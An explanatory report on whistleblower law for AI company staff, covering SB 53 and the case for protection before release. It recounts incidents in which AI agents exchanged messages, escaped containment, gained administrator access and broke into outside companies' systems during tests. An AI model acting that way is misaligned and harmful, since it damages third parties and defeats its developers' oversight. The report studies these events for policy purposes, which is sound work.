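# Whistleblower protections at AI developers: when they take effect and how staff are told

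## What it means to protect an internal report at an AI company

Whistleblower protections are the laws and company rules that shield people from punishment by their employer for reporting wrongdoing or danger at work. At companies that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the danger may come from the product itself. A model could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon or break out of the computer environment where its developers test it. The people who train and test a model can notice such dangers before anyone outside the company has used it, but they can also lose their jobs for reporting them.

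### Internal reports, external reports and retaliation

An internal report is a concern that a worker raises with someone inside the company who can investigate or correct it, such as a manager, a safety team, the legal department or the board. Complaining to a colleague who has no authority over the matter does not count. An external report raises the concern with someone outside the company. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) separates government bodies from all other outsiders, including the press. This distinction matters because some statutes protect a worker who goes to a regulator but not one who goes to a newspaper.

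Statutes also differ on whether they protect internal reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report suspected fraud at publicly traded companies, whether they tell a supervisor or the government. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report financial misconduct to one of two federal market regulators. An employee who reports only to a supervisor may therefore have a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley but not under Dodd-Frank.

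Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or any other harm an employer does to someone for reporting. Statutes protect best against the obvious forms. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, lists tactics that federal laws generally don't cover, including internal investigations meant to discredit whistleblowers, defamation suits against them, and the publication of their personal details online. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI worker who, in an anonymous survey, expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Subtle retaliation, such as a stalled promotion, is much harder to prove in court than a dismissal.

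People who report a concern can also be wrong about the facts. Whistleblower laws typically require only "reasonable cause to believe", so they protect someone who had good grounds for a report even if it proves mistaken.

### At-will employment

American workers depend on these protections more than most because every state except Montana presumes that employment is "at will". This means the employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any legal reason or none. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the employer may also cut pay or benefits without notice, whereas most countries allow dismissal only for cause. In California, where most of the companies that train frontier models have their headquarters, Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024) allows either side to end an employment of no specified term at will, on notice to the other.

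So an engineer in San Francisco who tells her manager that a model is unsafe, and is fired the next morning, has no claim unless an exception applies. The federal government's *Termination guidance for employers* lists retaliation for reporting "illegal or unsafe workplace practices" as an illegal reason for dismissal. But the guidance only summarises other laws, and an unsafe model is not obviously an unsafe workplace practice.

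Courts have also created an exception for dismissals that violate "public policy". Wilson and colleagues count forty-four states with this exception, though courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation. According to NCSL, a minority of states accept looser sources of public policy, such as professional codes of ethics. In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the legal research institute LawAI argues that these protections are hard to rely on because a worker must decide whether to speak before any court has examined her case, and often cannot predict, even with a lawyer's help, how a court will treat it.

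### A legal right and a company's promise

A statute and a company policy can forbid retaliation in the same words but work differently. Under a statute, a worker who suffers retaliation can typically sue or complain to a government agency, and may recover her job, lost pay and legal fees. A whistleblowing policy is a company document that sets out who may report what, to whom, and how the company will protect them. The company writes and applies the policy itself and can usually change it, whereas it cannot repeal a statute.

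A company's policy against retaliation can sometimes be enforced in court. NCSL counts 41 states, plus the District of Columbia, that recognise implied employment contracts, which a handbook or other written assurance can create. Employers can defeat such a claim with a clear disclaimer that their policies create no contractual rights, and they can reserve the power to change those policies at any time. A promise not to retaliate might therefore give staff grounds to sue only if the company made it without such a disclaimer.

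A company's policy can protect any honest safety concern from the first planning meeting onwards, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Few statutes go that far. Statutory remedies can also be slow. Wilson and colleagues recount that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that handles many retaliation complaints, took nearly four years to investigate the case of John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing.

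### The American patchwork

The Congressional Research Service's *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Anti-Retaliation Laws* (2013) covered forty federal laws, none of which gives private-sector workers a general right to report danger. Congress has legislated industry by industry, often after a crisis. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces Sarbanes-Oxley to Enron and Dodd-Frank to the 2008 crash. Workers in railways, aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety each have a statute. Tech workers have no dedicated one, as the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes, and must check whether another law covers them. The deadline for filing a retaliation claim is 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act and 90 days under the aviation statute, while a federal employee may have three years.

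AI workers have already tried to raise their concerns under a law written for another purpose. In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, about the company's restrictive agreements with staff. They also argued that a failure to keep public safety commitments misled investors. Wilson and colleagues point out that, under this argument, staff at a company that made no safety commitments would have nothing they could safely report.

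State law fills part of the gap. LawAI considers California Labor Code § 1102.5 the most important state statute for AI developers. It protects workers who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, either to a government agency or inside the company, and it bars employers from adopting rules that prevent such reports. The protection applies whether or not a model has been released, but the worker must be reporting a violation of law, or at least have reasonable cause to believe there is one.

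### What staff can see at each stage

A model passes through roughly six stages, and at each of them the people inside know things that outsiders cannot.

| Stage | What happens | What staff can observe and outsiders cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The developer chooses the model's size, data and safety tests | Which safety work managers cut or postponed |
| Training | Large computing runs form the model | New abilities as they appear in unfinished versions |
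| Testing | Staff, and sometimes invited experts, probe for dangerous abilities and behaviour | Raw results, including failures that a public summary may omit |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff or systems use the model before, or without, its release | What the model can reach inside the company, and how it behaves there |
| Release | People outside the developer gain access | Which known faults the company accepted in order to launch |
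| Later changes | The developer retrains the model, adds tools or alters safeguards | What changed between versions, and why |

In practice, the order is less tidy. Developers test while they train, and they may use a model internally for months or never release it at all. A model can also harm outsiders before release. In July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government body.

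### Danger without illegality

The uncertainty arises because most whistleblower laws protect reports of legal violations, and a company can train or release a dangerous model without clearly committing one. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though internal tests show that, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets past its safeguards), the model gives extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon. An employee who took the test results to the government would fall outside § 1102.5 unless the company's conduct broke some law or regulation.

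*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives an example in which the company behaves worse. An evaluation finds that a new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. Even then, Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. Because some US criminal laws are very broad, a creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but that doesn't help an employee who must decide whether to report before one happens.

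Staff at AI companies have been compared with those at Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999, and its successors. Courts took years to settle whether such services were legal, and the Supreme Court did not reverse lower-court rulings on Napster's successors until 2005. Someone who worked at one of those successors in 2003 could not have known whether she was reporting a breach of the law. An engineer who reports a worrying AI test result may face the same uncertainty, since AI is changing faster than file sharing did and few engineers are lawyers.

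Some laws instead protect reports based on the danger they describe. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, and Wilson and colleagues cite New York for a comparable rule. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades. The usual objection is that such a broad rule would let a disgruntled employee take technical secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold take this seriously, and favour protecting reports of danger only when they go to the appropriate government officials or to someone inside the company. They accept that fears of highly speculative harm will probably remain unprotected. That is a real drawback for AI, because much of the worry is about what a model might do after the next round of training. The trade-secret objection hardly applies to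 internal reports, since the information never leaves the company.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made this complaint public in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as did two former ones. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

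The Right to Warn group began with Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI in April 2024. He had refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, his public account of the refusal started the conversations that brought the group together. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge.

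The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. They added that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". This left them only internal reporting, which they did not trust.

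The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" calls on AI companies to accept four principles. First, companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and should not withhold vested pay to punish such criticism. Second, they should set up a verifiably anonymous process for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Third, they should support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets. Fourth, they should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that staff should try an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, before going public.

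OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME. According to AIWI, Held also pointed to an anonymous hotline that OpenAI had opened about two months earlier. The signatories had asked for more than a hotline. They wanted anonymity that staff could verify and a way to report concerns outside the company.

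The letter describes no particular incident, so readers cannot tell from it whether either company had ignored a warning. Its claim about the law is easier to check, and both LawAI and Wilson and colleagues reached much the same view a year later. California has since passed SB 53 (2025), which protects some reports of danger even when no law has been broken, but only above a high threshold of harm. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes it as still pending after he tried to fast-track it in late September 2026.

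### When protection starts, and whether staff know

Workers can be unaware of protections they already have. One respondent in the survey that Wilson and colleagues quote said of government channels, "I had no knowledge of available whistleblower mechanisms", and believed that using them would have breached a confidentiality agreement. If that person worked in California and had a violation of law to report, § 1102.5 already offered protection. The survey answers come from a handful of respondents and were published before the full results, so they cannot show how common this mistake is.

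An employee may also know the company's whistleblowing policy by heart and still have no legal protection, because the statute doesn't cover a model that small, that kind of danger, or her job. When protection starts depends on its trigger, the event or threshold that brings a developer, model or worker under it. The trigger can usually be found in the text of the statute or policy. Whether staff know of the protection depends on the notice their employer gives them, meaning the statement of their rights that the law requires, and on what they remember of it when a test result worries them. Finding out what they know requires asking them.

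## The argument for protection before a model is deployed

The argument for early protection has four premises. First, a model can do serious harm before its developer releases it. Second, the staff who train and test the model see the danger before anyone else. Third, fear of retaliation keeps some of them silent. Fourth, a report made before release can prevent harm that would already have happened by the time of a later report. If all four are true, protection that starts on release day comes too late, and the law should protect staff while the company trains and tests the model.

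Bullock and Arnold base their case for federal legislation mainly on the second and third premises. The first premise used to be the most speculative of the four, but since the summer of 2026 it has had the best evidence.

### Harm before release

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company attributes it mainly to an internal research model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI was running the model as large numbers of agents, copies that each work through a task on their own, and had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds details from the company's technical report. The two accounts give this sequence:

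| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet | An internal team noticed instances of both |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over an internal software service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the service, then regained internet access after its repair | The security team repaired the service and testing resumed |
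| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI had not yet linked the intrusion to its tests |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert led staff to stop test runs and trace the intrusion to them |

According to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. The company says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

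METR, which evaluates AI models, ran a separate investigation, for which two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could redact anything that was not already public, although METR says that, apart from what it notes, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts. Their findings support the first premise but do not test the other three, because the investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's handling of the events.

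OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during six runs, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords and access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour. The models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm. Two of the three models involved, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, are publicly named products. Anthropic does not say whether they were already on sale when they were tested, so some of the runs may not count as pre-release.

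Other companies have had similar incidents. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed break-ins by its models during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Scorah and Petras (2026) write in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* that, in April of that year, Anthropic said its unreleased Mythos model had left a test environment and emailed a researcher.

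Testing can be riskier than deployment, because developers often switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software in the same test could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic likewise says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did.

An unreleased model can also cause harm if it is stolen. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Bullock and Arnold describe it, would protect reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign government steal a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A thief would get the model without the safeguards that the developer planned to add for release.

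None of the companies reported physical injuries, and nothing they disclosed approaches the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in California's SB 53 definition of catastrophic risk. The incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before release, but the claim that it could do so catastrophically still depends on what more capable models would do in the same position. OpenAI treats that possibility as real and calls the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control.

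### Who notices first

The OpenAI case partly supports the second premise. About six weeks before the breach at Hugging Face, an internal OpenAI team saw the agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, which nobody outside the company could have known at the time. But Hugging Face itself disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.

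Nobody at Anthropic noticed the incidents for about three months. Neither the company nor its testing partner knew that the models could reach the internet, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the break-ins either. Once staff searched the transcripts, they found all three incidents within two days. The evidence was already in the company's records, but protection from retaliation cannot help someone report evidence they have not read.

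Software may therefore do some of this work better than people. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company had not applied the system to these tests. A person still has to act on an alert, and the staff who received one on 27 June let the test go on. A system that monitors models also would not detect a manager cutting a safety test short to meet a launch date.

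Research on other industries generally supports the premise. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that whistleblowing speeds up the detection and correction of problems more than external monitoring does. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page, cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, a compliance software firm. Among the companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third said their whistleblowing channels had uncovered over 80% of the loss. These are the companies' own estimates, and they concern financial misconduct, which is very different from a dangerous test result.

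A better reason to rely on AI staff is that few other people can examine an unreleased model. It has no customers to complain about it and no independent researchers testing it. Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025 that the other ways for government to learn about such a model, including safety evaluations before release, outside audits and incident reports, were mostly not mandatory in the United States. They also point out that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, even though the industry it supervises is far better understood than AI.

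### Fear and other reasons for silence

Evidence that fear silences AI staff is thin. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier AI companies and says they suspect that raising a concern would achieve nothing, or might even be a trap. One respondent to its anonymous survey said it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the company's whistleblowing procedures. AIWI campaigns for stronger protection and does not say how many people gave such answers.

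The financial stakes make the fear plausible. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff work at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them.

Employees also keep quiet for reasons other than fear. *Promoting internal whistleblowing in organizations*, a summary of economic research from IZA World of Labor, lists moral reluctance and unfamiliarity with the procedures alongside fear. Protection from retaliation does little about either, and nothing for someone who expects to be ignored.

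People who go to a regulator have usually spoken up inside the company first. AIWI cites the SEC's 2021 report to Congress, in which three-quarters of award recipients had initially raised the matter within their organisations. The journalist who wrote the Transformer article says almost all the whistleblowers he had worked with had tried and failed to use an official channel before they came to the press. Both observations cover only people who eventually spoke up, not those too frightened to say anything, so they don't show that fear matters less than the third premise supposes.

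Nothing published about the Hugging Face incident suggests that fear of retaliation played a part. OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings. Its account doesn't mention retaliation, though a company would have little reason to disclose it. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message exchange or its significance. The on-call staff in June had the facts but judged that the test could continue. Legal protection for whistleblowers would not have corrected that judgement. OpenAI has promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run.

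The argument holds even if few employees are afraid to speak up. Only a handful of people may understand a particular test result, and if the one who finds it alarming has a mortgage and unvested shares to worry about, they could stay silent and the concern could go unreported.

### Whether an early report prevents harm

The main evidence for the fourth premise comes from accounting research. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies, using data from NAVEX Global, which provides reporting systems to employers. Companies with more internal reports later faced fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and the sums involved were smaller.

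CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives effect sizes from an earlier version of the study. It compares companies whose use of the internal reporting system differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly heavy user. Over the following year, the heavier user had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer material lawsuits and paid 20.4% less to settle them. The researchers found no evidence that companies that used their internal systems more were reported to regulators more often.

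These figures are associations, and good management could explain part of them. Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right* notes that larger and more profitable companies can spend more on governance, including hotlines. Stubben and Welch controlled for related differences between companies, but statistical controls can't capture everything about how well a company is run. Some coverage ignores this and presents the link as causal. The law firm Constantine Cannon's *Interview with George Washington University Professor Kyle Welch* introduces the research as finding that healthy whistleblowing systems "tend to make companies more profitable".

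Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits, even though more wrongdoing should lead to more of both. They considered this bias, which works against their finding and so makes it harder to dismiss.

The study is harder to apply to AI. Of the reports, 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as discrimination and harassment, while 8.1% concerned workplace safety. The researchers could not read the text of the reports, so they could not trace an individual warning to a harm that someone then prevented. Public companies in the United States have had to operate internal reporting systems since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, so the study compares companies where staff use these systems a lot with companies where they use them little. It offers some support for the idea that internal reports help a company avoid trouble, but it does not test whether legal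 protection produces more of those reports.

Reporting systems can also do damage if reports lead to nothing. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which the organisation punished misconduct only mildly and hesitantly, as its authors believe organisations usually do. The authors warn that such a system could make a company where misconduct is common look compliant. At an AI developer, a hotline could similarly reassure the board while managers set aside the reports.

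The OpenAI timeline is a more direct test of the argument, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, and it had six weeks to act. But the company did intervene on 5 July, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The security team had repaired a faulty service without understanding that the models were cooperating to get around their restrictions. The team in May had observed something close to this. An early report could have supplied that information, provided it reached someone who understood it and had the authority to stop the tests.

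Scorah and Petras, who co-founded an organisation that supports technology whistleblowers, wrote in April 2026 that recent disclosures had "not put any meaningful brakes on AI development", and blamed the shortage of laws to support them. Their complaint is about the direction of the whole industry. Staff who report a concern internally usually ask for something smaller, such as another week of testing or a repaired safeguard, which a company can grant without slowing other companies down.

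Delay matters most when the harm is hard to reverse. The registry that hosted the harmful software from Anthropic's test removed it automatically after about an hour, but by then it had already run on those 15 systems. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of a model after publishing the weights.

### Nuclear power and aviation

In some industries, the law already protects staff before a product goes into use. In nuclear power, section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act covers companies that hold a licence, companies that have applied for one, and the contractors of both. It can therefore protect an engineer who reports a fault in a reactor that has never run.

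The aviation statute AIR21 forbids retaliation against people who raise air safety concerns with their employer or the federal government. In 2020, Congress extended it to companies that hold federal certificates to design or produce aircraft, and to their suppliers. A certified manufacturer must comply with the statute while it is still developing its next aircraft. Wilson and colleagues also praise AIR21 for letting employees refuse work that they reasonably believe would violate aviation rules. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a right to refuse to run a dangerous test until someone has checked that the model can't reach the internet.

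These precedents show that Congress has been willing to protect people who work on unfinished products. They are less useful as templates, because both statutes protect reports about violations of safety rules. Nuclear and aircraft companies must meet detailed standards and get government approval before they operate a reactor or sell a new design. AI developers need no licence to train a model and have far fewer rules to break, so a copy of either statute would not protect an engineer who reports that a model is dangerous but legal. Railway law is a closer fit because, as Bullock and Arnold point out, it protects workers who report "hazardous safety or security conditions", which need not involve a breach of any rule.

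In one respect, the case for early protection is stronger in AI than in nuclear power or aviation. A model can break into another company's servers while its developer is still testing it, whereas a reactor cannot melt down before it is fueled and an aircraft cannot crash before it is built.

Aviation also shows that a statute alone may achieve little. Federal investigators spent nearly four years on John Barnett's complaint against Boeing. Another three years passed before he gave his deposition, and he took his own life while it was under way. OpenAI's agents went from their first message to the Hugging Face breach in two months. A remedy that takes seven years can compensate someone or perhaps deter the next employer, but it can't get a warning heard in time. Wilson and colleagues add that ten more Boeing employees came forward publicly only after the death of another whistleblower, Joshua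 Dean. These employees had seen hazards without knowing of one another, in an industry that already had its own whistleblower law.

### The objections

Employees who report concerns during training have incomplete evidence. The next round of training may remove a dangerous ability, and an alarming score may come from a badly designed test. IZA World of Labor lists misjudged reports among the drawbacks of internal whistleblowing, but a mistaken report made inside the company usually just takes time to check. Companies already accept that delay for automated warnings. Under OpenAI's new procedures, staff who receive one of the most severe automated alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It would be odd to stop work over an unconfirmed alert from software and then punish an engineer for raising an unconfirmed concern. The risk of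 error is a stronger objection to external reports, since a company cannot easily undo public alarm about a fault it was about to fix.

Companies also worry that external reports will expose trade secrets, especially before release, when competitors may not even know what a model can do. Wilson and colleagues reply that a whistleblower can often describe a danger without revealing anything of commercial value. The finding that a model poses a substantial risk need not be a trade secret, even if the company's testing method is one. If the evidence does include trade secrets, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act already allows a whistleblower to share them with a lawyer or government officials, or in a court complaint filed under seal. It does not protect someone who passes them to the press or a competitor. Wilson and colleagues found few examples of whistleblowers exposing trade secrets,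 which is reassuring, but they advocate stronger protection and so are not the most neutral judges.

According to Transformer, executives fear that their companies could become unmanageable. The worry has some basis. Stubben and Welch describe how an underperforming employee who expects dismissal might file a frivolous complaint to gain legal protection, and how anonymous reports might replace frank conversations with managers. Bullock and Arnold answer that a ban on retaliation is an unusually light form of regulation. It does not stop a company from releasing a product or require it to adopt any safety practice. But their answer understates the burden, because a manager who dismisses a poor performer shortly after a report may have to prove in court that the two were unrelated. An AI developer might also receive many reports in the weeks before a launch, when managers have the least time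 for them. The lower settlement costs at companies with heavily used reporting systems suggest that the burden is bearable, though most of those companies were not under pressure to release a frontier model quickly.

The last objection is that general law may already be enough. Several experts told Transformer that existing protections might cover AI workers. The European Union protects people who report breaches of EU law, and American workers may be able to frame a concern as a financial irregularity, as OpenAI staff did in 2024. California's § 1102.5 covers internal reports of illegality made before a model is released.

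These laws tend to work better after something has gone wrong. Once a model has broken into another company's servers, an employee can point to a recognisable legal problem. In late May, OpenAI's staff could have pointed only to agents that were exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the company's wishes, and it is far from obvious which law that violated. A law that protects reports of danger would be most useful at that stage. However, Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that a statute framed around public health might cover some catastrophic risks but not clearly others, such as a model's power to persuade. SB 53 also covers only some developers and workers.

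## What event starts the protection

A law protects an employee's report only if the law is in force, it covers her employer, the model has reached any stage the law requires, and she holds a job the law covers when she reports. Summaries often fail to separate these conditions. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes SB 53 as applying from 1 January 2026 to "large frontier developers deploying new or substantially modified frontier models". That fits the duty to publish safety documents, but the whistleblower protection is not limited to large companies or to model releases, as an engineer who read the summary might conclude.

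### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. An employer that dismissed someone in December 2025 for a safety warning therefore did not violate the Act. The Act has no rule for an employee who gave a warning in 2025 and lost her job over it in 2026. A court would have to decide whether the date of the warning or the date of the dismissal determines if the Act applies.

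The Act's staff protections bind only a "frontier developer". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company counts from the first day of the training run if it intends to pass that threshold. The total includes further training of the model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For example, a company might plan to stop after a main run of 8 × 10^25 operations. If it then decides to add 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, and the company becomes a frontier developer partway through the model's development.

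An employee may find it hard to tell whether the law covers her company, because that depends on a computing budget that perhaps only a few managers have seen and on what they intend to do with it. The Legislature seems to have foreseen this problem. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check.

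Under SB 53, a company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer while it plans the next, so the Act already applies during planning. A company planning its first frontier model isn't covered until it begins training. If one of its engineers complains that managers have cut a safety test from the plan, and they dismiss her before training starts, the Act doesn't protect her. The Act also doesn't define when training begins, so it is unclear whether small trial runs before the main one count.

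Once a company qualifies, the Act protects warnings about catastrophic risk from its "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. A company that gives METR access to an unreleased model for testing has therefore not deployed it, but its staff already have protection. The staff protections refer to any "foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, so an employee of a frontier developer could also warn about a model much smaller than the company's largest. The Act would not cover the same warning if the small model came from a company that had never approached the threshold. The Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass more laws.

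The stage does have an indirect effect. SB 53 protects reports of a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk and reports that the developer has violated the Act's own safety and transparency rules, some of which apply only at release, when the company must publish a report about the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to put safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a full shutdown mechanism in place before initial training. If that bill had become law and a company had started training without a way to shut the model down, any employee in California could have reported a violation of law under § 1102.5. Under SB 53, the employee would probably need good grounds to believe there was a catastrophic danger, and a job that the Act covers.

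The remaining condition is the employee's job. SB 53 reserves its own protections for a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, adds that the employee must be based in California. An employee's status can change without any change to the model. An engineer who moves from the safety team to a sales role loses SB 53's protection for later warnings of danger, although § 1102.5 still covers her if she reports a violation of the Act.

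Late amendments to California's SB 53 removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that such amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The Future of Privacy Forum still describes the law as protecting contractors, but the final text refers only to employees.

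OpenAI's runaway agents show how the conditions work together. When an internal team noticed in late May 2026 that the agents were reaching the internet, SB 53 had been in force for almost five months, and Kodama and Chen name OpenAI among the developers it governs. The law's protection applied even though the model was unreleased. A team member fired for warning her manager could have had a claim if her work included managing such risks and she had good grounds to see a danger on the scale SB 53 requires. That scale would have been difficult to show in May, before the agents had broken into another company.

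### Past the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold

SB 53 places its heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", defined as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to the Assembly committee, an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million.

A start-up that used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model and earned $300 million last year would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so its staff would get only part of what the Act provides.

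| What SB 53 provides | Frontier developer with $300 million in revenue | Frontier developer with $600 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on retaliation against covered employees | Yes | Yes |
| Notice of rights to covered employees | Yes | Yes |
| Use of the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported | No | Yes |
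| Quarterly sharing of reports with officers and directors | No | Yes |
| Published safety framework that the company must follow | No | Yes |
| Regular summaries to the state of catastrophic risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties for breaking the Act's safety and transparency rules | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

Staff at the start-up can warn a manager or call the Attorney General, but the company doesn't have to give them a way to report internally and anonymously. They also have fewer violations to report. A large developer breaks SB 53 if it skips a test it promised in its published safety framework, which is its own set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. The start-up can skip the same test without breaking SB 53, unless it has also made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. SB 53 forbids every frontier developer to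 make such statements, but its penalty clause names only large ones.

Because investment does not count as revenue, a company that has raised billions of dollars and sold almost nothing could train a model as capable as any on the market without having to give its staff an anonymous channel. A company whose annual revenue climbs from $200 million in 2025 to $900 million in 2026 also stays in the lower tier until 1 January 2027, whatever it trains in the meantime. By contrast, a small lab inside a big technology group is a large developer from its first frontier training run, because the group's revenue counts.

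The lack of an anonymous reporting channel may matter less at very small companies, because if only five people understand a test result, a manager can probably guess which of them wrote the report.

### The European Union

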